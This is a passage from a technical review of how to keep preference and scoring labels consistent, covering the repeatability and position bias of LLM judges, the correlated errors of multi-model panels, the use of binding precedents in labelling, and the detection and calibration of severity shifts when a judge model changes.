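A revision that only reorders existing principles should leave the verdict unchanged wherever those principles don't conflict. In the datasets that Buyl and colleagues studied, 15–20% of pairs would then need relabelling, or 150,000 to 200,000 in a project with a million labels. This estimate is a deduction from their definitions, and it depends on correctly identifying the pairs where principles conflict. Adding a new principle would require more relabelling because it could change the verdict on any pair.

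Keeping all the old labels after a revision can leave most labels wrong on the pairs that the developer meant to change, even when the estimated change is small. With 72% agreement, a typical label is right about 83% of the time. If the revision reverses 9% of verdicts, the old labels still match the new standard 77% of the time overall, but about 83% of them are wrong on the reversed pairs.

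## Experiments on whether an LLM judge repeats its verdicts

An LLM judge keeps no memory between calls, so a developer can rerun it on the same pair as often as the budget allows, whereas a person may remember their first answer. Even with the same model and guideline, the judge's verdict may change because of random sampling, the order of the two responses, the wording of the prompt or the answer scale. To measure one of these effects, the developer changes only that factor and compares the verdicts with those from reruns where nothing was changed, since some verdicts differ even then.

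### Random sampling

A language model writes one token at a time and draws each from a set of probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature $T$, a token whose original probability is $p_i$ has the probability

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a judge at temperature 1 picks the direct lisinopril answer 60% of the time and the cautious one 40%. Two runs then agree 52% of the time. At temperature 0.6, the direct answer's share rises to 66% and agreement to 55%. At 0, the judge takes the most probable token, so it always picks the direct answer. This makes its verdict repeatable, but the underlying probabilities are still 60% and 40%, and the direct answer is no more likely to be right.

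The verdicts of LLM judges that run on a provider's servers still vary a little at temperature 0, probably because small rounding differences between runs can change a verdict when two options are almost equally likely.

### Swapping the two responses

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers with a single prompt template, at temperature 0 and with built-in reasoning switched off or limited where possible. The researchers measured repeatability for 17 of the judges on two public datasets. MT-Bench has 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers labelled with human preferences, and JudgeBench has 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness in subjects such as mathematics and coding. Each judge saw every pair three to five times and in both orders. The researchers disabled caching so that stored answers would not be counted as repeat verdicts.

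| Judge | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Verdict changes when order is swapped, MT-Bench | Same, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen was the most repeatable judge in the study, but its verdicts also depended most on presentation order. Rerunning it with the order unchanged would have shown almost perfect consistency but would not have revealed this dependence.

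Norman and colleagues call the repeatability figure Krippendorff's alpha, but their other results imply that it is raw agreement between runs. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 matched its own majority verdict in 97.9% of runs. With three runs per pair, that means about 6.3% of pairs split two to one, so any two runs disagreed on 4.2% of pairs on average. They agreed on the other 95.8%, which is exactly the reported 0.958. If both labels were equally common, alpha would be about 0.92.

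The raw agreement figures give a baseline for the order test. Qwen's verdict changed on 0.8% of reruns and 18.9% of swaps, so the order accounts for almost all of the changes on swaps. Opus's verdict changed about as often on reruns (4.2%) as on swaps (3.8%), so the order explains little of its inconsistency. Minimax's verdict changed on 11% of reruns, and its reversals hardly favoured either position overall, so much of its inconsistency looks like noise.

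On JudgeBench, a judge that changes its verdict when the two responses are swapped must be wrong in at least one order. Its error rate across both orders is therefore at least half the rate at which it changes its verdict. For Qwen, this minimum is 18%. The developer can calculate it without correct labels, provided that each pair has one right answer.

### Two studies of one benchmark

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found judges much less consistent on MT-Bench. They ran three judges three times each with the same prompt and settings. Alpha was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.507 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen 3 32B.

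Part of the gap arises because alpha corrects for chance and raw agreement does not. But the gap remains on a measure that can be calculated for both studies. Qwen 3 32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of pairs. In the later study, the corresponding figure is about 94% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 83% for Minimax, one of the least repeatable judges.

The choice of models is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, since Llama 3.3 70B, a close relative of Haldar and Hockenmaier's least repeatable judge, scored 0.954 in the later study. The settings differed much more. Haldar and Hockenmaier used a temperature of 0.6 and asked for an explanation before the verdict, and two of their judges were reasoning models, which write long chains of thought. Each sampled word gives two runs another chance to diverge, and a different explanation can lead to a different verdict. Norman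 and colleagues removed most of this variation. They also cite earlier tests in which judges repeated more than 95% of verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

The two studies also used different items, because Haldar and Hockenmaier kept only the 761 comparisons with at least two human labels. Neither study ran the same judge under both sets of conditions on MT-Bench, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from temperature and how much from the written reasoning. A developer should measure repeatability with the settings it will use for labelling, because a judge's repeatability at temperature 0 with reasoning off is weak evidence of its repeatability at temperature 0.6 with reasoning on.

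### Layout, length and wording

A new generation of chatbot may use more bullet points or write longer replies, and a judge should not change its verdict for that reason alone. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents software that tests for this. The software changes a response's spacing or indentation, paraphrases it, or makes it longer or shorter without changing its content. It also submits exact copies, and versions altered so that the correct verdict is reversed. The researchers tried it on four judges, with about ten items per test, and the figures below are averages over the judges. PERSUADE contains school essays scored from one to six, while judges give yes-or-no verdicts on safety for HarmBench and FORTRESS.

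| Change to the response | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact copies) | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout (average of three tests) | 42.5% | 55.6% | 78.3% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |

These percentages measure how often the judge matched the expected label, including in the test with exact copies. A judge that gave every copy the same wrong verdict would score zero on that test despite being perfectly stable. Comparing each row with the first is therefore the fairest way to read the table. Layout changes lowered the score by about 13 points on HarmBench and 5 on FORTRESS, while paraphrasing lowered it by 26 points on FORTRESS but did not lower it on HarmBench. On PERSUADE, judges scored higher on the altered essays than on the untouched ones, which is hard to explain except as noise.

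Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes disrupt judges more than paraphrasing does, but only the HarmBench results clearly support this. With ten items, a single verdict moves a judge's score by ten points. They also found judges more fragile on essay scores than on yes-or-no verdicts. This is partly a result of the measure, because a judge has more ways to miss an exact score out of six. The software is more valuable than these first results, since a developer can run the same tests on hundreds of anchor items.

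Rewording the judge's prompt is a separate test. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The accuracy of their majority vote stayed between 71.8% and 72.9% when Kohli reworded the prompt, listed the labels in reverse or raised the temperature from 0 to 0.5. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 69.2%. Accuracy can stay steady even when individual verdicts change, so the developer should count the changed verdicts item by item and subtract the number that change when the same prompt is rerun with the same settings.

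Better prompts don't seem to make a judge much more repeatable. Haldar and Hockenmaier added ten worked examples, a request for step-by-step reasoning, or both to a prompt for judging the accuracy of summaries. No judge's alpha changed by more than 0.015.

### When scores and choices conflict

A judge can also contradict itself when asked for a different form of answer. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had judges score each response from one to five and then choose between responses in pairs. Llama 3.1 70B's scores conflicted with its choices on 23.3% of pairs.

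The definition of conflict is broad enough to include a judge that gives both lisinopril answers a 4 and then prefers the direct one, even though a five-point scale can't show a small difference. TrustJudge asks for a score out of 100 and averages over the probabilities that the judge assigns to each score. Averaging also works on the original scale. Suppose the judge gives the direct answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and the cautious answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely score for both is 4, but their averages are 4.4 and 3.6. The full method reduced conflicts to 14.9%.

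Wang and colleagues also looked for inconsistent preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They found at least one inconsistency in 15.2% of sets of five responses. Most involved ties, for example when A ties with B and B with C but the judge prefers A to C. This need not be irrational, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Some of the ties were also artificial, because under the standard procedure developers show the judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ.

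TrustJudge instead adds up the probabilities from the two orders. Suppose the judge's log-odds favour the direct answer by $d$, and whichever response comes first gains a further $b$. The log-odds for the direct answer are then

$$d + b \ \text{ when it comes first}, \qquad d - b \ \text{ when it comes second}$$

With $d = 0.3$ and $b = 0.8$, the judge gives the direct answer a 75% chance of winning in one order and 38% in the other. The standard procedure records a tie, but averaging the two probabilities gives 56%, so the direct answer correctly wins. Averaging cut the share of contradictory sets from 15.2% to 4.4%.

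Agreement with the human-verified verdicts rose much less, from 80.4% to 81.6%. That gain may come partly from having fewer ties, since a tie counts as an error whenever the human-verified verdict is not a tie. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which most of the providers in Norman and colleagues' study did not offer.

### Both orders and repeated votes

Running the judge on both orders of each pair has the clearest justification of the inexpensive remedies, because it cancels a steady preference for one position. It doubles the cost, and the developer has to decide how to handle pairs where the verdicts differ. Discarding them would remove more than a third of JudgeBench for Qwen 3 8B, mostly close calls. Recording a tie keeps them but loses any slight preference. Adding the judge's probabilities across the two orders, where the provider exposes them, keeps both the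 pairs and the slight preferences.

Repeated voting reduces the effect of random variation. If a judge picks the right response 70% of the time on some pair, a majority of three votes is right 78% of the time. If the judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 35% of the time, so voting makes the label more stable but less accurate. Voting has almost no effect with a judge like Qwen 3 8B at temperature 0, whose fifth vote would nearly always repeat the first if the responses were shown in the same order.

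Haldar and Hockenmaier compared majority voting with switching off sampling (temperature 0) on the summary task. A majority of three runs raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each label, by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points over a single run. Switching off sampling lowered it by 0.2 to 0.7 points. They conclude that switching off sampling hurts performance, but these losses are no larger than the usual variation between single runs. Temperature 0 is a reasonable choice for a developer who can make only one call per pair, though it also removes the evidence of which pairs were close.

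### Panels of different models

Votes from different models should in theory correct more errors than repeated votes from one. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But if 15% of pairs fool every judge, for example because one answer is long and confident but wrong, and the judges' other errors are independent, the majority is right only 84% of the time, even though each judge is still right 80% of the time. Adding more judges with the same weakness could not raise that above 85%.

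Kohli estimated how much independent information a panel contains. Let $k$ be the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ the average correlation between their errors. The effective number of votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they were worth only about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of those errors may be defensible readings, since the reference was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed. However, the correlation was slightly higher on 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, where the labels are less open to dispute. On those pairs, the panel was right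 92.7% of the time and its best member 95.5%.

Without trusted labels, a developer can't know which judge is best, so a panel may still be the safer choice. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling e-commerce data, a panel of 21 judge configurations amounted to only 2.6 effective votes but outperformed every individual judge.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several kinds of panel on the same 400 RewardBench pairs.

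| Panel | Judges | Effective votes | Average judge | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

The three frontier judges came from different companies but shared more of their errors than the weaker models did. Adding the five weaker judges to all six frontier ones roughly doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised majority-vote accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The panel of three frontier judges reached 93.3%. On 300 pairs about safety, however, the 11-judge panel was more accurate than those three judges, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. The effective number of votes measures how precisely a panel estimates an average error rate, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict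 the accuracy of a majority vote.

Studies disagree on whether choosing judges from different model families helps. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Kohli found a difference of only 0.05, and in each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different companies. More elaborate ways of combining votes have not solved the problem of shared errors, and the stable methods that Kohli tried recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to them.

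Shared errors also distort comparisons between models or between panels. If ten judges vote on 100 pairs, the developer should therefore count 100 observations, not 1,000. Hossain and colleagues drew thousands of samples from such data. For one type of question, 28% of all samples showed a difference that was significant when they pooled the votes but not when they counted each pair once.

### Repeatable and wrong

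In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small LLM judges score 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama 3 8B gave identical scores in all three runs for 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average score of nine people were only 0.28 and 0.34, respectively. Llama's scores differed from the human scores by 28 points on average, compared with 19 for Qwen, so a more repeatable judge can be less accurate. Both judges are far weaker than current models, so the size of the gap doesn't carry over to a frontier judge.

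Repeatable errors also do more harm in training data than random ones, because collecting more labels from the same judge does not average them out. Putting responses in random order stops a judge's preference for the first one from favouring either model, but it does not remove a preference for longer responses.

Norman and colleagues recommend using at least three runs, both answer orders, a chance-corrected statistic and two different benchmarks before relying on a judge. They also advise checking for position bias whenever repeatability exceeds 0.95. These checks are inexpensive and would have flagged Qwen 3 8B. Repeating runs and swapping the answer order would not reveal that a judge is mistaken about how late a patient can safely take a missed dose of lisinopril, because it would choose the same answer each time. Other models trained on similar text might well agree with it. To find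 that error, the developer needs a pair that a pharmacist has labelled.

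## Experiments with past decisions as precedents

A pharmacist's decision on one question about a missed dose can reveal an LLM judge's mistake. It can also settle later questions of the same kind if raters and LLM judges must treat it as a precedent. Courts in England and the United States decide many disputes this way, and researchers have tried versions of the idea on people and on LLMs.

### Following, distinguishing and overruling

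Under the doctrine of *stare decisis*, a court must follow an earlier decision if the facts of the new case are the same in every respect that matters. Otherwise it may distinguish the earlier case by pointing to a difference that justifies another outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that the court can't base this distinction on a fact already present in the earlier case. Doing so would imply that the earlier court was wrong, and only some courts have the power to overrule a decision on that ground.

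Suppose panel 1's verdict for the direct lisinopril answer is binding. If a pregnant user asks the same question, a rater on panel 2 may distinguish the precedent, because lisinopril can harm a fetus and the original user did not mention pregnancy. The rater can't distinguish it on the ground that all dosing advice carries some risk, since panel 1 faced that risk too. A rater who thinks panel 1 was wrong still has to choose the direct answer, but can ask someone with more authority to overrule the verdict.

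Raters follow an example only as far as they believe it was right, but they must follow a binding precedent even when they disagree with it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah's view that a system of precedent makes judges follow some decisions they disagree with. A developer that has just replaced generalist raters with nurses needs the nurses to follow earlier decisions in this way, provided the old standard is worth keeping.

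Philosophers of law disagree about how much weight past decisions deserve. Treating like cases alike is a good reason to stick to an earlier choice when the arguments on both sides were about equal, but it doesn't justify repeating a mistake. A better reason to follow even doubtful decisions is that doing so makes fallible people who disagree with each other more predictable.

Written rules still leave a lot of disagreement. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content* (2026) had models apply the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Varying how detailed the instructions were changed only 4–5% of a model's decisions. When two models disagreed about a post, they also tended to cite different rules, and people who judged which model had decided better agreed only weakly with each other (kappa 0.27). A recorded decision can settle such a case when more detailed instructions and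 a second opinion don't.

But precedents also need interpretation. A court once held a manufacturer liable to someone who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The ruling could be read as covering only drinks, anything people consume, or any product that can cause injury. Likewise, the lisinopril verdict could be read as covering one drug, all blood pressure drugs, or all prescription medicines. If panel 2 reads it more broadly than panel 1 did, the standard changes even though the stored decision hasn't. Courts seldom spell out the scope of a ruling, but a developer can require whoever records a precedent to state its scope.

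### Case Law Grounding

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) turns the legal practice of following precedent into a procedure for people or LLMs. Software retrieves the past cases closest in meaning to the new one (15 in the main experiment), and a rater or an LLM marks each as a precedent or not applicable. The software then gives the new case the most common decision among the precedents. If two decisions tie, it uses the one with the closest precedent. If there are no precedents, it uses the decision from the closest retrieved case.

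Suppose, for example, that a preference pair concerns a user who has missed a dose of amlodipine, another blood pressure drug. The software retrieves five past pairs (invented for this example), each with a direct and a cautious answer.

| Past question, nearest first | Winner | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed dose of lisinopril | Direct | Yes |
| Missed dose of amlodipine, user pregnant | Cautious | No, pregnancy changes the risks |
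| Missed dose of losartan | Direct | Yes |
| Missed dose of atenolol | Cautious | Yes |
| Missed dose of insulin | Cautious | No, a mistimed dose can be dangerous at once |

Two of the three precedents that apply favour the direct answer, so it wins. If all five had counted, the cautious answer would have won. If the rater had also rejected the losartan case, the remaining two would have tied, and the lisinopril case would have broken the tie because it is the nearer of the two.

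The rater's selection matters because similar wording is a poor guide to which facts count. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) objects to searching for precedents by similarity of meaning because whether two cases are comparable in law is a value judgement. The amlodipine question from a pregnant user differs from the new one in a single, decisive detail.

With preference labels, the developer also has to record what kind of answer won and why. A moderation label like "remove" means the same thing for any comment, but "response A won" doesn't help a rater judge a new pair.

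An LLM judge could also select precedents by their outcomes, because Chen and Zhang include the past decision in the prompt for judging whether a case is relevant. A judge that prefers caution could reject precedents in which the direct answer won, and a person who saw the outcomes could do the same. Hiding the winner until after the selection would make this harder.

### Tests with five groups

Chen and Zhang compared their procedure with written rules, using 95 people and the LLM GPT-4 Turbo. Thirty-five Reddit users decided whether to keep or remove comments in one of three communities. Sixty people from a crowdsourcing site, grouped by whether they had ever been targets of toxic posts, rated the toxicity of social media posts from one to five. A moderation decision counted as accurate if it matched what the community's moderators had done, and a toxicity rating counted as accurate if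 it matched the group's average, rounded to a whole number. The table shows accuracy with binding precedents minus accuracy with written rules, in percentage points.

| Group | People | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, never targets | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Toxicity, past targets | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| r/Games | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |

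The human samples were small. Each person judged ten cases, and r/Coronavirus had only one batch of ten comments, for which the researchers sought three people per method. A gain of 23.3 points is seven decisions out of 30. The four significant human results have p-values between 0.010 and 0.045, and after correcting for testing five groups, these are no longer clearly below 0.05. The LLM results remain significant after that correction, and all ten differences are in the same direction. Precedents probably helped people, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

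After selecting precedents, participants also gave their own verdict, which didn't have to follow the precedents. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on written rules. The pattern was reversed in r/AmItheAsshole, where free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than rule-based ones. Chen and Zhang suggest that precedents have less to clarify in this community because it tolerates ambiguous comments, but that doesn't explain why the same precedents helped as non-binding examples.

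These results are weaker evidence for binding precedents than they appear. Finding a significant gain for one version but not the other does not show that the two versions differ. Participants were also free to answer as they liked, and software derived the binding decision from their selections, so they weren't working under a binding rule. Raters who know that their selection determines the label may select differently.

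The number of retrieved cases mattered less. Accuracy levelled off at about three cases for one toxicity group and five for r/Coronavirus, but was still rising at ten for r/Games. Differences between neighbouring case counts were not significant. Chen and Zhang advise against retrieving very few cases because results with one or three were erratic.

The experiment measured how well people and an LLM reproduced a group's decisions on moderation and toxicity, not whether successive panels agree with each other. Panels that match a standard more often will usually agree more often too. However, panels that use the same library would also share its mistakes, which could raise their agreement without making them more accurate.

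A developer could test how well precedents keep labels consistent when raters rotate by randomly assigning new raters to use the guideline alone, the guideline with examples, or the guideline with binding precedents. All three groups would relabel pairs that the previous panel labelled and that aren't in the library. The method that best preserves the standard would be the one whose group comes closest to the previous panel's labels.

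### Recorded decisions against facts

An LLM judge that reads past cases in its prompt and then decides freely is using them as examples. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how such examples affect a judge's decisions in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. They gave models a written policy, a request for a refund or similar claim, and three past cases. They then changed either the recorded decisions or the facts of the past cases, but kept the request the same.

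In one case, a customer asked the video game shop Steam to refund a game after an update removed its advertised co-op mode. The customer had played for three hours. Steam's policy guarantees a refund only under two hours of play and leaves other requests to discretion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in none of six tries when the prompt contained three similar cases recorded as denied, but approved it every time when the same cases were recorded as approved.

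The main experiment had 65 such requests under nine public policies. All were close calls that DeepSeek had approved in some trial runs and denied in others. The past cases were copies of the request with a few details changed so that the policy supported either approval or denial. The table gives DeepSeek's approval rate for the new requests.

| Decision recorded on past cases | Their facts support approval | Their facts support denial |
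|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Denied | 5.6% | 28.7% |

In tests by Yao and colleagues, switching the recorded decisions on past cases from denied to approved raised approval by 41.7 points on average, with effects ranging from about 30 to 55 points across three models and two sets of policies. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When no decisions were shown, approval was 26 points lower with past cases that deserved approval than with cases that deserved denial, perhaps because a request with three hours of play looks worse beside three requests with less than two.

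A model that notices what a request lacks could be distinguishing it from the precedents, as a good lawyer would. If so, the push toward denial should fall mainly on requests that deserve denial. Yao and colleagues checked this against the consensus of three human annotators. The push was 25 points on requests the annotators would approve and 23 points on those they would deny, so it clearly moved some decisions away from the human answer. The margin of error on the difference is about 25 points, so the push may still be somewhat stronger in one group.

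Even correctly recorded past decisions can change a judge's standard. DeepSeek approved 55.1% of requests when shown no past cases, 44.1% when shown correctly recorded approvals, and 28.7% when shown correctly recorded denials. A developer who adds precedents to a judge's prompt should test the judge again as if it were a new version.

The recorded decisions mattered much less when the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Switching the decisions then moved approval by 9 points instead of 43, while the facts still moved it by 22. Yao and colleagues also used past cases from other requests and found an effect of only 4 points on 72 requests that were mostly clear-cut. A wrong record is therefore most dangerous when it closely resembles a new, finely balanced case, which is also where a developer has most to gain from a correct one.

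The two studies are compatible because their judges used precedents differently. In Case Law Grounding, the LLM assesses one past case at a time and software counts the votes, so the facts can influence which cases the LLM selects but can't directly affect the final decision. The drawback is that a wrong record gets a full vote once the LLM selects it.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to preference labels, because Yao and colleagues' models approved or denied a single request, whereas a preference label compares two responses. If an excellent past answer makes both new responses look weaker, much of that effect might cancel out in the comparison, as a rater's severity does.

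### Re-deciding the stored cases

Yao and colleagues also tested a safeguard against wrong records. They built a store of 468 past cases and reversed up to half of the recorded decisions. Before the judge saw a retrieved case, a model decided it afresh, and the new decision replaced the recorded one.

When a quarter of the records were reversed at random, using the records unchecked shifted the judge's decisions 15.7 points toward the errors. The researchers had aimed to cut this shift by at least 70%. Four versions of the safeguard cut it by an estimated 31–50%, but none of these reductions was clearly different from zero. A further analysis that isolated the effect of the reversed records was more encouraging. Without the safeguard, the reversed records shifted decisions by 18 points when the errors were random and by 40 points when they were in the cases most likely to be retrieved. With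 the safeguard, both shifts fell below 10 points.

The analyses differ because only the planned measure counted the checking model's own mistakes. Hiding the recorded decisions altogether required no extra resources and worked about as well against random errors, but it worked less well when the errors were in the most similar cases.

Automatic re-deciding has a more basic flaw for a developer who wants continuity. A new judge's reading of the old cases replaces the standard that the precedents were supposed to preserve. It would be safer to use the new decisions only to flag doubtful records for people to review.

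### Judges that remember past verdicts

Few LLM judges keep a lasting record of precedents. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed judges that carry out checks before reaching a verdict and found that most store notes only during a single evaluation. One system did have memory modules, but they seemed to bring little benefit and may have passed errors from one step to the next.

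When an expert corrects an LLM judge's verdict and explains why, Databricks' *MemAlign* stores the case and extracts a general principle from the explanation. For each new evaluation, it gives the judge all the principles and the most similar stored cases.

Databricks tested the system on five kinds of task, including choices between two responses. On cases for which it had already received feedback, it was often more than 90% accurate, while methods that automatically rewrite the judge's prompt often stalled between 70% and 90%. On new preference pairs, it did about as well as those methods. These are a vendor's results for its own product. They suggest that memory helps a judge more with repeating settled verdicts than with judging new pairs, which is still useful in a long project where the same questions return.

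The developer should approve each extracted principle and give it a version number, like any other rule. Otherwise, an expert's comment on one medical answer could become a principle that affects every later comparison, which would in effect change the guideline without notice.

A judge shouldn't see its own earlier verdict on an item during a consistency test. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that an earlier score left in the prompt makes a new one less independent.

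### Adding and overruling precedents

A project needs a library of past decisions before it can require raters to follow them. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed a way to build one and tried the early steps on legal advice. They collected 33 questions, and 20 legal experts in six workshops identified which facts should affect the response. In a question about a mobile game company that sells user data, for example, one such fact was whether the company's advertisers also collected data. GPT-4 then wrote variants of the question that changed only that fact. In the remaining step, members of the public would judge how appropriate different kinds of response are, from a refusal to specific advice.

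Feng and colleagues didn't test whether the library makes decisions more consistent, but the variants would suit a labelling project. A developer could store the lisinopril question along with versions in which the user is pregnant, has kidney disease or has already taken a double dose. The versions that change the verdict would show raters where the precedent stops applying.

They also caution that a case makes a weak precedent if key details are missing or people have no firm view about the outcome. Missing details are easy to fix, but a lack of firm views is harder to handle, because legal theory suggests that a settled answer is most useful when the arguments are evenly balanced. If raters are applying the developer's judgement, the developer can make one answer binding. In a project meant to discover what users prefer, however, a binding precedent would erase real disagreement among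 them.

Binding precedents also spread one rater's mistake to every later label on the same topic. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on each of 100 topics. If they label independently, about a fifth of the labels on every topic are wrong, but the majority is right and the reward model can still learn the correct preference. If the first rater's verdict on each topic binds everyone else, all the labels are wrong on about 20 topics, and collecting more labels won't help. Having three raters decide each precedent by majority vote would reduce this to about ten topics, and five raters to about six, as long as their errors are independent.

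The problem gets worse if every new label automatically becomes a precedent. A search could then retrieve 15 cases whose labels all trace back to the same early mistake, and the software would count them as 15 votes. Only decisions that people reached independently and then approved as precedents should enter the library.

Courts limit the damage through a hierarchy. A lower court can't overrule a higher one, and an appeal court generally needs more than an ordinary mistake to overrule its own earlier decision. A labelling project could let raters follow a precedent or explain why it doesn't apply, let senior reviewers add precedents, and let only the guideline's owners overrule them. Raters need an easy way to report a precedent they think is wrong, because otherwise they can avoid it only by inventing a reason it doesn't apply.

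Precedents can also hide drift. If a precedent requires every rater to choose the direct answer, their labels look stable even when most of them have come to favour caution. On a random sample of pairs, raters should record their own verdict before they see any precedents. If these verdicts increasingly disagree with the precedents, either the raters have drifted or the precedents are out of date, and the developer can investigate before changing either.

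### Precedents after a guideline change

When the guideline changes, an old precedent can keep the previous standard in force. Suppose the developer decides that all dosing questions should go to a pharmacist. Raters who follow the lisinopril precedent would still prefer the direct answer, while those who follow the guideline would prefer the cautious one. To prevent this, each precedent should list the guideline version and the rule it is based on. Revising that rule would suspend the precedent until someone with authority confirms, reverses or removes it.

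*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system built around such updates. It assumes that the meaning of posts stays fairly stable while policies change, so the system keeps using the same models to retrieve past cases. A policy change requires editing the labels on stored cases, the thresholds attached to them and the links between policies and labels, but no retraining.

Editing stored labels works when software counts them as votes, but it may not be enough when a judge reads the precedents and makes its own decision. In Yao and colleagues' study, reversing the recorded decisions had a large effect when the past cases were near-copies of the request, but a much smaller one when they came from a different request. A developer who reversed the lisinopril precedent without changing the written guideline could therefore get cautious verdicts on missed lisinopril doses and direct ones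 on other drugs.

Chen and Zhang note that recording the precedents behind each decision makes the decision easier to audit. The same record lets a developer find every label that an overruled precedent helped to decide. The developer should redo or drop those labels before the next training run, whether the precedent was wrong from the start or the policy has since changed.

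## Tests of detecting and correcting a change of judge model

Replacing a judge model can change labels throughout a project even if the guideline and its precedents stay the same. Researchers have tested several ways to detect and correct such a change, mostly with judges that score one text at a time. The detection methods should also work fairly well for preference labels, but the main remedy in these studies, calibrating the scores, works poorly for them because it can't change which of two responses wins.

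### Twelve judges and the same essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* treats LLM judges as an exam board treats its markers. Twelve models from four providers scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 11 of them also scored 1,400 English school essays. In each set, every judge scored the same essays three times, so differences between the judges' averages could not come from the essays.

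ENEM essays receive up to 1,000 points. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure severity, so a developer who compared Llama (0.50) and Sonnet (0.53) by correlation alone would have missed the 219-point difference between them.

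Trained human raters differed far less than the LLM judges. On the English essays, the two human raters' average scores were never more than 1% of the scale apart, while the judges' averages spanned 15–33% of it. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with two people exaggerates the contrast, but the standard deviation of the judges' severities was still 8–15 times that of the human raters.

The study also compared five pairs of older and newer models on the ENEM essays.

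| Change of model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. They went in both directions, even within the Sonnet family, so a developer can't assume that a newer judge will be stricter. All the models ran on one hosting platform, and some of each change may come from how the platform ran them.

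Before collecting data, the author predicted that severity would change but agreement with human scores (weighted kappa) would not. Agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases, so a developer who tracked only kappa would have had some warning, but would not have known whether scores had gone up or down.

### What calibration removed

The simplest correction is to measure a judge's average difference from human scores on some anchor essays and subtract that difference from its other scores. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) on new essays, averaged over the 12 judges.

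| Anchor essays | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| 10 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 |
| 100 | 160 |

Ten anchors achieve most of the possible improvement, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose a judge's disagreements with the human scores on single essays have a standard deviation of $s$ once the average difference is gone. An average taken from $n$ anchors is itself off by about $s/\sqrt{n}$, so the typical error after correction is

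$$s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

With $s$ at 159 points, this reproduces all three corrected figures, so adding anchors cannot bring the error below 159. Stretching the judge's scale as well as shifting it reduced the error to 154, which was not clearly better.

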